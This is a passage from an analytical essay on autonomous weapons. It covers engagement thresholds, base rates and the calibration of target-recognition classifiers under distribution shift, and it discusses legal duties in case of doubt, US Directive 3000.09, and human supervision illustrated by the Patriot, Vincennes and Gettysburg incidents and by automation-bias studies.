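*In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* accepts that no set of rules can cover every contingency and proposes training weapons as well as giving them rules, so that they pick up moral habits much as children do. Arkin objects that operators could not reliably predict what such a system would do, and that it could not give a proper reason for its actions afterwards. The objection about prediction is the more serious one for a cautious setting, because a commander who does not know when a weapon will hold fire cannot decide which losses to accept.

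Human Rights Watch has a better argument about timing. Under the law, the expected harm to civilians must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. Human Rights Watch notes that this depends on conditions when the weapon strikes, which may differ from those when somebody designed or launched it. *E* and *X* can change in the same way. Suppose a navy launches a weapon in the middle of a war with *E* equal to *L* and *X* at zero, which gives a threshold of 0.50. An hour later the two governments agree a ceasefire, and a mistaken attack would now do 99 times as much harm as a missed one. The threshold should now be 0.99, but unless somebody can reach the weapon, it will keep firing at contacts it rates at 0.60. Shorter missions would help, as would settings that expire, like those Leys proposes for submarines that lose contact, but neither would help in the first minutes after the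 political situation changed.

Arkin would address most of these difficulties by using the weapons only in narrow, well-understood situations, where the machine needs much less than a person's full moral sense. Human Rights Watch doubts that armies would respect the limits. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that a force could lawfully drop them on an isolated military target in a desert, but forces later used them widely in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and in Lebanon in 2006. The comparison doesn't show whether a rule for the open desert can work, but it does give reason to worry that armies may use a threshold chosen for the desert in a town.

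### Weapons that guard people

Arkin's proposed missions raise a further problem, because in all of them people may depend on the robot to shoot in time. In his counterpoint to *The Case For Banning Killer Robots* in Communications of the ACM, he suggests using robots to clear rooms, counter snipers and protect the perimeter of a demilitarised zone, working "alongside soldiers, not as a replacement". If a robot hesitates over a sniper, the sniper may kill someone. The robot is still as expendable, but *L* now includes the soldiers next to it, so the threshold drops towards the one for the ship.

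This does not make the formula wrong. A low threshold may be right for a weapon that guards a crew against missiles far out at sea, where few harmless things move that fast. But nobody can promise a robot that will both risk its own destruction to avoid shooting a civilian and reliably protect the patrol it walks with. Those goals require different settings in doubtful cases, and the people on the patrol will probably prefer the one that protects them.

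Commanders can change the calculation by changing the mission. If the robot enters a building while the soldiers stay behind cover, it can look around before firing with less risk to them. A ship can carry a backup gun. If that gun stops nine out of ten of the missiles that the first weapon lets through, the expected loss from holding fire falls from 30 to 3. With *E* at 9 and *X* at zero, the first weapon's threshold then rises from 0.23 to 0.75, which makes it much more cautious without any improvement in its software. But this works only if the backup still has time to fire after the first weapon has waited, and the navy has to buy and crew both.

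## Can a weapon tell that it is in doubt?

An engagement threshold of 90 per cent gives no protection if the weapon rates contacts as 95 per cent likely to be hostile when most of them are harmless. This can happen even with an excellent sensor, because the chance that an alarm is real also depends on how common attacks are.

### The same alarm in peace and in war

Suppose a sensor catches 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of harmless contacts. On a quiet border, perhaps one contact in a thousand is an attack. Out of 100,000 contacts, the sensor would then catch 99 of the 100 attacks and raise false alarms on 999 of the 99,900 harmless contacts. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9 per cent, would be real. In a war where half of all contacts are attacks, the same sensor would raise 49,500 real alarms and 500 false ones, so 99 per cent of its alarms would be real.

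The base rate, or prior, is the share of all contacts that are hostile, regardless of what the sensor reports. An attack is 99 times as likely as a harmless contact to set off this sensor, so each alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99.

| Hostile share of contacts | Chance of attack after one alarm | After a second, independent alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 99% |
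| 1 in 12 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 2 | 99% | 99.99% |

A weapon with a 90 per cent threshold should therefore ignore a single alarm on the quiet border, but fire on the same alarm once more than one contact in twelve is hostile. It cannot determine from its sensor which of these situations it is in. Somebody has to supply the base rate from intelligence reports, recent history or a judgement about the other side's politics. Petrov's belief that nobody would start a war with five missiles was information of this kind, which a satellite could not have provided.

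In a crisis, people disagree about the base rate, and there is no record of a thousand similar crises from which to estimate it. If a nervous official raises the estimate from one in a thousand to one in twelve, the weapon will fire on a reading that would not have triggered it the day before.

A second sensor helps a great deal, as the last column shows, but only if the two go wrong for different reasons. The Soviet alert in 1983 had passed 28 or 29 checks, but if one patch of sunlit cloud could satisfy all of them, together they provided little more evidence than a single check.

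Accuracy figures for sensors usually leave out the base rate. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller cite a security scanner that can identify the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. If it caught 95 per cent of armed people and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of unarmed ones, fewer than one alarm in fifty would be right in a town where one person in a thousand is armed.

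### Calibration

Software that recognises objects in images usually attaches a confidence score to each answer. The software is well calibrated if these scores match how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, gives the example of answers scored at 0.8, which should be correct about 80 per cent of the time. To check this, researchers group the software's answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers. The average gap is the calibration error.

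A standard way to reduce the error is temperature scaling. Suppose a network scores a vehicle three points higher as military than as civilian, which the usual formula converts to 95 per cent confidence. Engineers test the network on images kept back from training and find that it is generally overconfident. They then divide all its scores by a single number, the temperature, chosen so that its confidence best fits those results. With a temperature of 2, the lead shrinks to 1.5 points and the confidence falls to 82 per cent. The network still classes the vehicle as military, but a weapon that needs 90 per cent confidence to fire now holds fire.

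This works only while conditions resemble those in the images the engineers used. Departures from those conditions, called distribution shift, are common in war. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, mention armies that change their uniforms and surroundings that change during the fighting. The base rate can shift too. If half the vehicles in the training images were hostile, the network's confidence that a vehicle is hostile may be about right for a war but far too high for the quiet border. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for that with the arithmetic above, but most other shifts have no simple correction.

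For a long time researchers mostly tested calibration on data that resembled the training data, according to *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). *Beyond Accuracy*, by Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), provides some of the most relevant recent evidence for a weapon that looks down from the air. They had 16 image-recognition models, half of them trained on satellite or aerial pictures, classify scenes photographed from above. On clear images the models were right 84 per cent of the time, with an average calibration error of less than 4 percentage points. The researchers then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity.

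At the middle level of cloud, accuracy fell to 34 per cent, and at the heaviest, with the whole image covered, to 15 per cent. Wrong answers are understandable in those conditions, but the models' confidence did not fall to match their accuracy. Almost all became overconfident, and under the heaviest cloud their calibration errors ranged from 32 to 82 points. Sensor noise did even more damage, while blur did comparatively little.

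Temperature scaling made practically no difference, because the researchers had set the temperature on clear images, as an engineer would have to do before deploying a weapon. For the models trained on satellite and aerial images, the calibration error under medium cloud was 40.0 points without scaling and 40.3 with it. Averaging the answers of five separately trained classifiers helped somewhat under medium cloud, but for one of the models it made calibration worse under the heaviest cloud. A classifier based on a statistical method called a Gaussian process roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

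Surprisingly, models trained on aerial pictures were more overconfident on bad aerial pictures than models trained on ordinary photographs, whose error under medium cloud was about 24 points. Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the aerial models' internal description of an image changes too little when the image gets worse, so the last stage of the software gets no sign that anything is wrong. They present this as a hypothesis because it rests on correlations and one of the aerial models does not fit the pattern.

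The models' calibration ranking on clear images was almost unrelated to their ranking under medium cloud (the rank correlation was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order). A ministry that picked the best-calibrated model using clear images would have learned very little about which one to trust in bad weather. The clouds were artificial, though, and the researchers retrained only the last stage of each model, so a fully retrained system might do better.

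Newer methods hold up better. In tests on road scenes, *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) found that standard corrections helped less as inputs degraded, until they were hardly better than none. Corrections that also accounted for how densely known data surrounded a new input did consistently better, including when the software was trained in Boston and tested in Singapore. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports a 40 per cent cut in calibration error on Camelyon17, a collection of medical images from different hospitals. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) reports lower errors than most rival methods at every level of shift on a standard set of small photographs. The remaining errors may still be large, and none of these tests used battlefield images.

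Calibration is also hard to repair after the shift. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* explains that the usual techniques need correctly labelled examples from the new conditions. For a weapon over enemy territory, those labels may be available only after somebody inspects what it hit.

### Abstention and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier can also give no answer when its confidence is too low, which is called abstention. In the simplest version, engineers set a minimum confidence, and the software passes any case below it to a person or another sensor.

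Lehmann and colleagues tested this by discarding the 10 per cent of answers in which each model had least confidence. The remaining answers were more accurate on clear images, but the benefit shrank towards zero as the cloud thickened, because many of the errors were among the confident answers. Across all the kinds of damage, about one test image in ten changed a lot in the model's internal description and still received a wrong answer with more than 90 per cent confidence, so a weapon with a 90 per cent threshold would have acted on that answer.

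Abstention also doesn't settle what the weapon should do next. A drone over an empty sea can circle and look again, but a gun protecting a ship has only a few seconds, and if the contact is a missile, abstaining means failing to intercept it. Somebody must choose beforehand whether the weapon should hold fire, ask a person, or shoot when it is uncertain.

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles anything in the training data. Before a network classifies an image, it turns the image into a long list of numbers, and similar images get similar lists. Engineers can store the lists for the training images and measure how far a new image's list is from the closest stored ones. If the distance is above a set limit, the system flags the image as unfamiliar, however confident the classifier is.

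Lehmann and colleagues think such signals are more promising than confidence, but leave open whether the signals would improve calibration. A distance check works only if the list of numbers changes when the image does, and in their results the aerial models' lists changed least. The check might therefore work worst on these models, which were also the most overconfident.

Where to set the limit is not obvious either. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) studied unfamiliar inputs alongside radar images of ten types of ground target. Its other images included random noise, photographs converted to look like radar data, and targets seen from a higher angle, which shortens their shadows. A weapon should reject noise, but if it also rejects every tank seen from a new angle, its owner will soon raise the limit, and more of the truly strange inputs will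 get through.

### Deception

Unlike clouds, which obscure a target by chance, an enemy looks for the weapon's weak points. The ICRC argues that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime, partly because of hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals) and other countermeasures. A low calibration error means only that the weapon's confidence matches its accuracy on average, so an enemy can still exploit the cases where it doesn't.

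A good decoy can defeat all the methods above. A convincing model of a tank resembles the tanks in the training data, so it will pass a distance check and the classifier will be confident. Decoys also change the base rate. If an enemy puts out nine decoys for every real tank and the weapon cannot tell them apart, nine in ten of its confident answers will be wrong. These errors mostly waste ammunition. It is more dangerous when somebody makes a harmless place look hostile, as in Leys's example of a radar on the roof of a school.

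An enemy can also exploit a weapon's doubt. If the weapon holds fire whenever it detects something unfamiliar, an enemy may be able to protect a tank just by painting it strangely. Each trick that works gives the weapon's owner a reason to make it less cautious, even if the owner doesn't want to endanger civilians.

*Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in radar images, lists stable performance under jamming and adversarial perturbations (small changes designed to fool a classifier) among the goals for such a system. The ICRC holds that a commander must understand how a weapon will react to deception before using it, much as the user of a guided bomb must know whether smoke or false GPS signals will throw it off. That is hard to do if the enemy has yet to invent the deception.

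### Why intent is harder to measure than identity

To find out whether a classifier is well calibrated, researchers need to know the right answers. They can get these for an object's identity, for example by photographing a thousand tanks and a thousand buses and counting the classifier's mistakes.

There is no such collection for intent. Tense encounters between rival navies are rare compared with pictures of vehicles, and their outcomes often do not show what the other side intended. The captain of a ship that turned away may never have planned to attack, or may have lost the nerve to do it. During an encounter, a captain may still be undecided, and the decision may depend on what the weapon does. A system could still display "70 per cent hostile intent", but nobody would have a good way to check whether such estimates were right seven times in ten.

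The same action can also have different meanings. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he wants to sell them, the law still protects him from attack, but if he means to help the enemy, he loses that protection while he does so. A soldier bending to put down a rifle may look to a sensor like one about to raise it. States even disagree about what a white flag means. Belgium and France are among those that take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

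Heller replies that legal judgments mostly depend on visible acts, and Trabucco and Heller make the same point about surrender. This reply doesn't help when a warship turns towards another without signalling anything.

People misread intent too, sometimes when the instruments are right. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that the computers on the *Vincennes* correctly showed the Iranian airliner climbing, while the crew believed it was descending to attack.

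Trabucco and Heller describe another case in which American soldiers in Afghanistan saw a group of women and girls cutting grass with sickles. There had been attacks in the area before, so the soldiers assumed hostile intent. They mistook the sickles for guns, and they mistook the women for men because the women were carrying the grass in their headscarves. They killed one and injured four others, aged between six and seventeen.

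The soldiers may have counted the earlier attacks twice. The attacks were a reason to assume a higher base rate of hostile strangers there, but they also seem to have changed what the soldiers saw. Trabucco and Heller expect a machine to avoid this, because expecting to find the enemy will not make it take people for fighters. A well-designed machine could keep the base rate separate from what its sensors detect. But it *should* take the base rate into account somewhere, and a network trained mostly on pictures of fighters will have a high one built in without anybody having chosen it.

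One way to learn about intent is to act and watch the response. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that a system under cyberattack could issue a warning first, since an intruder who carries on is more likely to be acting deliberately. Ships and aircraft can do the same by radio. But the warning takes time, and a pilot may fail to answer only because the radio is broken.

### The legal duty in case of doubt

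The law of war has a rule for cases of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough to trigger it. Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) applies a similar rule to objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Article 57 requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. The United States has not joined the treaty. Lawyers generally regard the rule about people as binding on every country anyway, but they disagree about the rule on objects.

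Schmitt and Thurnher read "doubt" here as the degree of doubt that would make a reasonable attacker hesitate in the same circumstances. If any doubt at all counted, soldiers could hardly ever shoot. They apply the same test to what is feasible. A commander who could send a drone to take a closer look should do so, unless the risk to the drone is out of proportion to the information it would gather. On this reading, the law sometimes requires an army to risk a machine, but only as much as a reasonable attacker would.

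Schmitt and Thurnher then propose to turn the rule into an adjustable setting. The weapon would give values to what its sensors detect. A small figure would lower the likelihood that the target is lawful, because it might be a child, while someone firing a gun would raise it. As with Arkin's governor, people would decide before launch how much doubt should make the weapon hold fire. Commanders could change this limit by radio during the mission if they learned, say, that refugees had entered the area. Future weapons might adjust it themselves, for example by allowing more doubt about vehicles heading towards friendly troops. Schmitt and Thurnher admit that measuring doubt precisely would be very difficult.

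They also say that a weapon may tolerate more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a quiet area. This could count the number of enemies twice. If many enemies are nearby, the base rate is higher, and a well-calibrated weapon will already report a higher probability for the same reading. Lowering the threshold as well, for the same reason, would repeat the soldiers' mistake in Afghanistan. A lower threshold is justified only if the stakes have changed, for instance because friendly troops will die if the weapon waits.

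The ICRC rejects this approach for attacks on people. It holds that judgments about who is a civilian "cannot be reduced to mathematical formulae or numerical values" that engineers could code into a weapon. It also does not accept that technical features, such as a mechanism that switches the weapon off, are enough by themselves to meet the duty to take precautions. The law may require an army to use a different weapon if doing so is feasible and would reduce harm to civilians by letting a person step in.

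Schmitt and Thurnher answer that people still make the judgment, but earlier, when they choose the limit and when they decide to launch. Others go further, according to the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, and argue that the law requires competent and reasonable analysis, but not necessarily by a human.

The two sides are closer than this suggests, since both positions favour short missions in places where little can change. Schmitt and Thurnher share Human Rights Watch's worry about timing, and concede that using a weapon becomes harder to defend the longer it has been since a person last set its values. The ICRC says that the user must be sure in advance that every possible strike will be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, and concludes that this is possible only under strict limits. The two sides disagree mainly about people as targets, and the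 ICRC has the better case on this for now. Its examples of surrender and injury depend on intent and context, and nobody has shown that a machine's estimates of doubt about these can be trusted.

In 2026 the ICRC wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict. It was still not asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons, one of its experts told Al-Monitor. In August the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) objected that the draft text governments were considering had no ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The draft had also dropped a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, radars and warships. The paper proposed wording for both. In December *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the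 ICRC's law and policy blog, again called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

Trabucco and Heller, who oppose a ban, recommend a similar limit. Machines that cannot tell who is protected would be allowed to attack only targets that are unquestionably lawful. This is a sensible rule for protecting civilians, because a warship is much easier to recognise than a fighter in ordinary clothes and will not become a civilian object during the mission.

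The rule does much less to prevent escalation. The presumptions in Articles 50 and 52 protect civilians, so they do not apply to a foreign frigate whose captain may be about to attack. Tanks, radars and warships are also the targets whose destruction another government is most likely to treat as an act of war.

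## Does a human supervisor keep the system cautious?

The people who design and command supervised weapons answer most of these worries by saying that nobody asks the machine to settle a doubtful case alone. People decide where it may search, for how long and for what kind of target. They also decide how freely it may fire, and they can stop it. If this supervision works, the weapon needs very little understanding of politics or intent, because the people around it supply the caution.

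### Limits set before launch

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), a paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes seven principles meant to keep people responsible for the use of such weapons and to make attacks on the wrong target less likely. As precedent, it notes that American forces have long restricted weapons that find their own targets. These weapons may attack only approved types of target and search only a set area for a set time.

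CAPTOR, a deep-water mine from 1979, released a torpedo when its sonar picked up a Soviet submarine. Nobody supervised it once it was active, but it was very unlikely to hit the wrong vessel because it ignored surface ships, there were no civilians at that depth, and allied submarines knew where the mines were.

Such limits do less on land. After the 1991 Gulf War, American engineers developed a small flying weapon called LOCAAS to hunt for mobile missile launchers. It could fly 70 miles and then search 62 square miles. LOCAAS passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought it too likely to attack the wrong target, especially on longer or wider searches. Arithmetic supports their concern. Suppose there is one harmless truck per square mile, and the software mistakes one truck in a thousand for a launcher. A single search has a 6 per cent chance of ending in an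 attack on a truck, and ten searches of different areas have a 46 per cent chance of at least one such attack.

CNAS reasonably takes the cancellation as proof of American caution. Its claim that eight decades of combat show these weapons to be safe is weaker, because most of the weapons in that record attacked a target, or a group of targets, that a person had picked. The Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which could search for a ship by itself, was never used in combat.

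John Canning, an engineer at the US Navy's weapons laboratory in Dahlgren, suggested a different kind of limit in 2006. An armed robot could destroy a weapon, such as a rifle or a missile launcher, on its own authority, but it would need a person's approval to attack whoever was using the weapon. Like the limit that Trabucco and Heller recommend, this does more to protect civilians than to prevent escalation. It is also hard to apply to a launcher with its crew inside.

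General Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander, told The Cipher Brief that "there are no truly autonomous weapons", because a person chooses the area, teaches the machine to recognise the target and sets the logic for "what, when and where to attack". Breedlove is right that people set the logic, but that does not guarantee caution. The owners of Altmann and Sauer's two swarms also wrote the rule that started the shooting. Breedlove himself says these weapons are bad at noticing a bus full of schoolchildren about to pass the target, and a person who set the logic a month earlier cannot see the bus either. He says the weapons' weakness at such judgements is why American forces keep people in the loop for so many tasks.

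### Modes and hold-fire orders

Once a weapon is in service, its commander can adjust how freely it fires. American air-defence units have three standing orders for this. Under "weapons free" they may shoot at anything they have not identified as friendly, and under "weapons tight" only at contacts they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" they may shoot only in self-defence or on a direct order. A commander can raise the engagement threshold for a whole region by radioing an order to move from free to tight, without changing the software.

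The Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which the computer recommends a shot and an operator has to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless the operator intervenes. The order "cease fire" prevents further launches. "Hold fire" also requires the crew to destroy missiles already in the air.

Aegis is more flexible. In *Army of None*, Scharre describes how a ship's officers write "doctrine statements", rules that link a contact's speed, height, direction and other features to a response. They can prepare several sets and activate the one that suits the situation. In most modes, a person must still act before a missile is launched. In Auto-Special mode, Aegis fires at anything that fits an active statement, but an officer can prevent launches by turning a key.

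The Phalanx gun has a hold-fire button too, but its bursts last only a second or two. In February 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* was in an automatic mode when it locked onto chaff, metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse radar. Four of the gun's rounds hit the *Missouri*. The button is of little use once a burst is over, so the crew mainly controls the gun by choosing when to switch on the automatic mode.

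### Directive 3000.09

The main American rulebook is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced the policy that Scharre's team wrote in 2012. It contains the rule about "appropriate levels of human judgment" that, according to Human Rights Watch, the January 2026 memo apparently dropped. CNAS points out that this rule doesn't always require a person in or on the loop, though some readers think it does. Senior officials can approve a weapon that nobody is able to stop.

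The directive contains a cautious default. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area that match its commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or seek an operator's input before continuing. This default applies when the weapon can't stay within those limits, so it does not stop a weapon that misidentifies a target with high confidence while inside its area and on time. The Pentagon also weighs caution against the mission. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, not as "never engaging targets".

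The directive requires three senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before they enter service. It exempts supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they aim at equipment and not people. This is reasonable, since the lives of a crew make *L*, the loss from holding fire, large. But it also exempts supervised weapons that defend *uncrewed* vehicles and vessels. By the formula for holding fire, these should be the least ready to shoot, because the owner stands to lose only a machine. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, although Scharre thinks cyberspace is where a war between machines could move too fast for people.

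The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". It is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019, seven years after the first version of the policy, that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. That could mean the armed forces were avoiding risky designs or that the exemptions covered nearly everything.

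The text may soon change. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text and ordered a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires military AI to be controllable, which it defines as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new rules should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That would matter for supervision, because a supervisor often sees the battle only through such software.

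In a letter to the defense secretary a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a hurried revision could lead to attacks on American troops, allies or civilians. He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into causing such an incident to get American forces expelled from the host country. A supervisor would then have to notice the deception as well as identify the target correctly.

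### The Patriot in 2003

CNAS says the Patriot can "revert quickly to human control", which it considers especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby. The invasion of Iraq tested this ability.

On 23 March 2003 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border, killing both airmen. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and it seemed to be heading for the battery. According to the British board of inquiry, the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado was probably not transmitting its identification signal. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so its crew had no wider picture of the aircraft in the area.

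The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and they fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. A supervisor was present and had time to hold fire, but the training made that the less likely choice.

The next day an American F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked onto the aircraft, and fired a missile that hit the radar. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that the computer had reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The battery's launchers were on standby, and an order came to bring them to "ready". The people involved thought this would only prepare the launchers in case the crew decided to fire,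 but the system was in automatic mode, so it launched as soon as the launchers were ready.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during a campaign in which coalition aircraft flew up to 41,000 sorties, or about 4,500 friendly flights for every missile. If the system mistook one flight in 10,000 for an attack, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real ones. The Patriot's procedures suited a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft, but the Iraq campaign involved few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended better identification equipment, a better shared picture of the airspace, and procedures that gave operators more control over the system's main actions.

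John Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Patriot for the Army Research Laboratory, thought the crews needed to change as much as the equipment. His review for the army recommended rethinking the operators' role and giving them much deeper training. In his view, a badly trained crew turns a supervised weapon into a fully automatic one, because the crew cannot tell when to overrule it. He was still criticising the army's training in 2017. This record gives some support to defenders of supervision, since the mistakes led to concrete proposals for slower and better-informed decisions. But the proposals came after the deaths, and giving crews a button to stop the weapon was easier than preparing them to judge when to use it.

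### When the machine was right

In the *Vincennes* shootdown, by contrast, the crew made the mistake. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system had worked properly and had recorded the airliner's civilian code, although The Forge attributes the shootdown to Aegis.

On 3 July 1988 the ship was in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member reported a signal typical of an Iranian F-14 fighter. The operator had probably left the identification equipment aimed at the airport, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground while the airliner flew on. From then on the crew interpreted what they heard as signs of an attack. Several reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, and the airliner did not answer their radio warnings. The captain had about 3 minutes and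 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The captain of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, watched the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat.

CNAS blames overloaded commanders and suggests that more automation to combine and process the data might have prevented the disaster. It might have, but the correct altitude was already on the ship's screens. To prevent the shooting, a machine would have had to warn the crew of their error or block the shot. If the captain had needed clearance from the computer as well as the crew, a rule against firing on a climbing aircraft with a civilian code might have saved the airliner. But an enemy who learned of that rule could exploit it by having a bomber climb while transmitting a civilian code.

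A more recent case suggests that better equipment has not solved this. On 22 December 2024 the *Gettysburg*, another Aegis cruiser, shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier over the Red Sea. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18, which narrowly escaped. The cruiser was defending the carrier group against Houthi drones and missiles, and its crew mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles. As with the *Vincennes*, firing required a person's decision. The navy's investigation, released a year later, criticised the captain's decision and pointed to poor preparation and trouble with the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft.

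These cases show that a person at the console is not enough to make a weapon cautious. They do not show that people make worse decisions than machines. Navies investigate disasters much more thoroughly than the occasions when an officer checked the screen again and did not fire, so nobody knows how many mistakes supervisors have prevented.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It matters here because a supervisor helps only by disagreeing with the machine when it is wrong.

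Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured the tendency in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. The gauges were always right, and some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, its users noticed it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid recommended something the gauges contradicted, its users followed it 65 per cent of the time. In the terms used here, people had more misses and more false alarms when their aid was faulty.

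*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) reports experiments that were closer to the use of a weapon. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as enemies or civilians. They then saw one again without its mark, classified it, and heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to launch a simulated drone strike. The robot's opinions were random. When it disagreed, people reversed their answers 58 per cent of the time in an experiment with 135 participants and 67 per cent of the time in one with 423. Accuracy fell from about 70 per cent for first answers to about 50 per cent for final ones.

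Deferring to the software greatly weakens a human veto. Suppose a weapon's software wrongly flags 50 of every 1,000 harmless contacts, and a supervisor judging alone would recognise 45 of those 50 as harmless. If the supervisor decides independently, the weapon attacks only five harmless contacts. If the supervisor defers to the software in two-thirds of the disagreements, he or she vetoes only 15 attacks, and the weapon attacks 35 harmless contacts.

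Trained air-defence crews may do better than these participants, who had little reason to trust their memory of a fleeting image and whose mistakes killed nobody. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a person or an AI system. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that training might help. But Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review of earlier research, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), that experts are prone to automation bias too, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. Practice at catching the particular machine's mistakes, which is what Hawley wanted, seems more likely to help than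 a general warning to be careful.

### How long a supervisor has

A veto also takes time. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, measures a weapon's danger by the damage it could do between when it starts to go wrong and when a person can correct it. For a supervised weapon, that interval includes the radio link's delay and the time the person needs to notice the problem, understand it and choose what to do.

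Consider a ship that detects something flying towards it. Let *D* be the distance at which the ship first detects the contact, *v* the contact's speed and *u* the speed of the ship's own missile. The ship needs to stop the contact at least a distance *m* away. Its missile takes *m*/*u* seconds to get there, and in that time the contact travels *vm*/*u*. The last useful moment to fire is therefore when the contact is *m*(1 + *v*/*u*) away. If the software needs *s* seconds to establish what it is tracking, the time left for a person is

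*t* = (*D* − *m*(1 + *v*/*u*)) / *v* − *s*

The table assumes that the ship must stop the contact 3 kilometres away, the ship's missile flies at 900 metres per second, and the software needs ten seconds. The detection distance is 25 kilometres because the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying 4 metres above the waves from a radar 16 metres up until the missile is about that close.

| Contact | Speed (m/s) | First detected (km) | Last useful shot (km) | Time for a person |
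|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow drone | 50 | 10 | 3.2 | 127 seconds |
| Subsonic missile | 300 | 25 | 4 | 60 seconds |
| Supersonic missile | 900 | 25 | 6 | 11 seconds |
| Subsonic missile, detected late | 300 | 8 | 4 | 3 seconds |

Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to read the alert, check it against one other source and press a button. That leaves enough time to check before deciding in the case of the drone and of the subsonic missile that the ship detects early. In the other two cases, the supervisor can only trust the machine or refuse on principle. Even enough time does not guarantee a good decision. The crew in the Tornado case had a minute and the *Vincennes* captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and both made the wrong decision.

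The supervisor gets the time shown in the table only if the weapon waits to fire. In automatic mode, it will normally fire as soon as it has a track. Against the subsonic missile, it would fire when the contact was 22 kilometres away, and its interceptor would reach the contact about 18 seconds later. A crew that can destroy its own missile in flight could still stop the attack during those 18 seconds, but a crew that has fired a gun cannot recall the rounds.

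A programmed pause would give human supervisors more time. If the ship waited 30 seconds before firing at the subsonic missile, its own missile would still meet the target nearly 10 kilometres away. If that shot missed, the crew would have another 19 seconds to fire again. The pause would therefore add fairly little risk against this kind of threat, but against the supersonic missile it would lose the ship.

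The number of missiles also limits how much a supervisor can check. If ten subsonic missiles arrive together and each check takes 15 seconds, one supervisor can check only four in the minute available. Automatic modes exist for this situation. But the supervisor could still make a judgment about the group as a whole, such as whether ten contacts flying in formation at that speed could be airliners.

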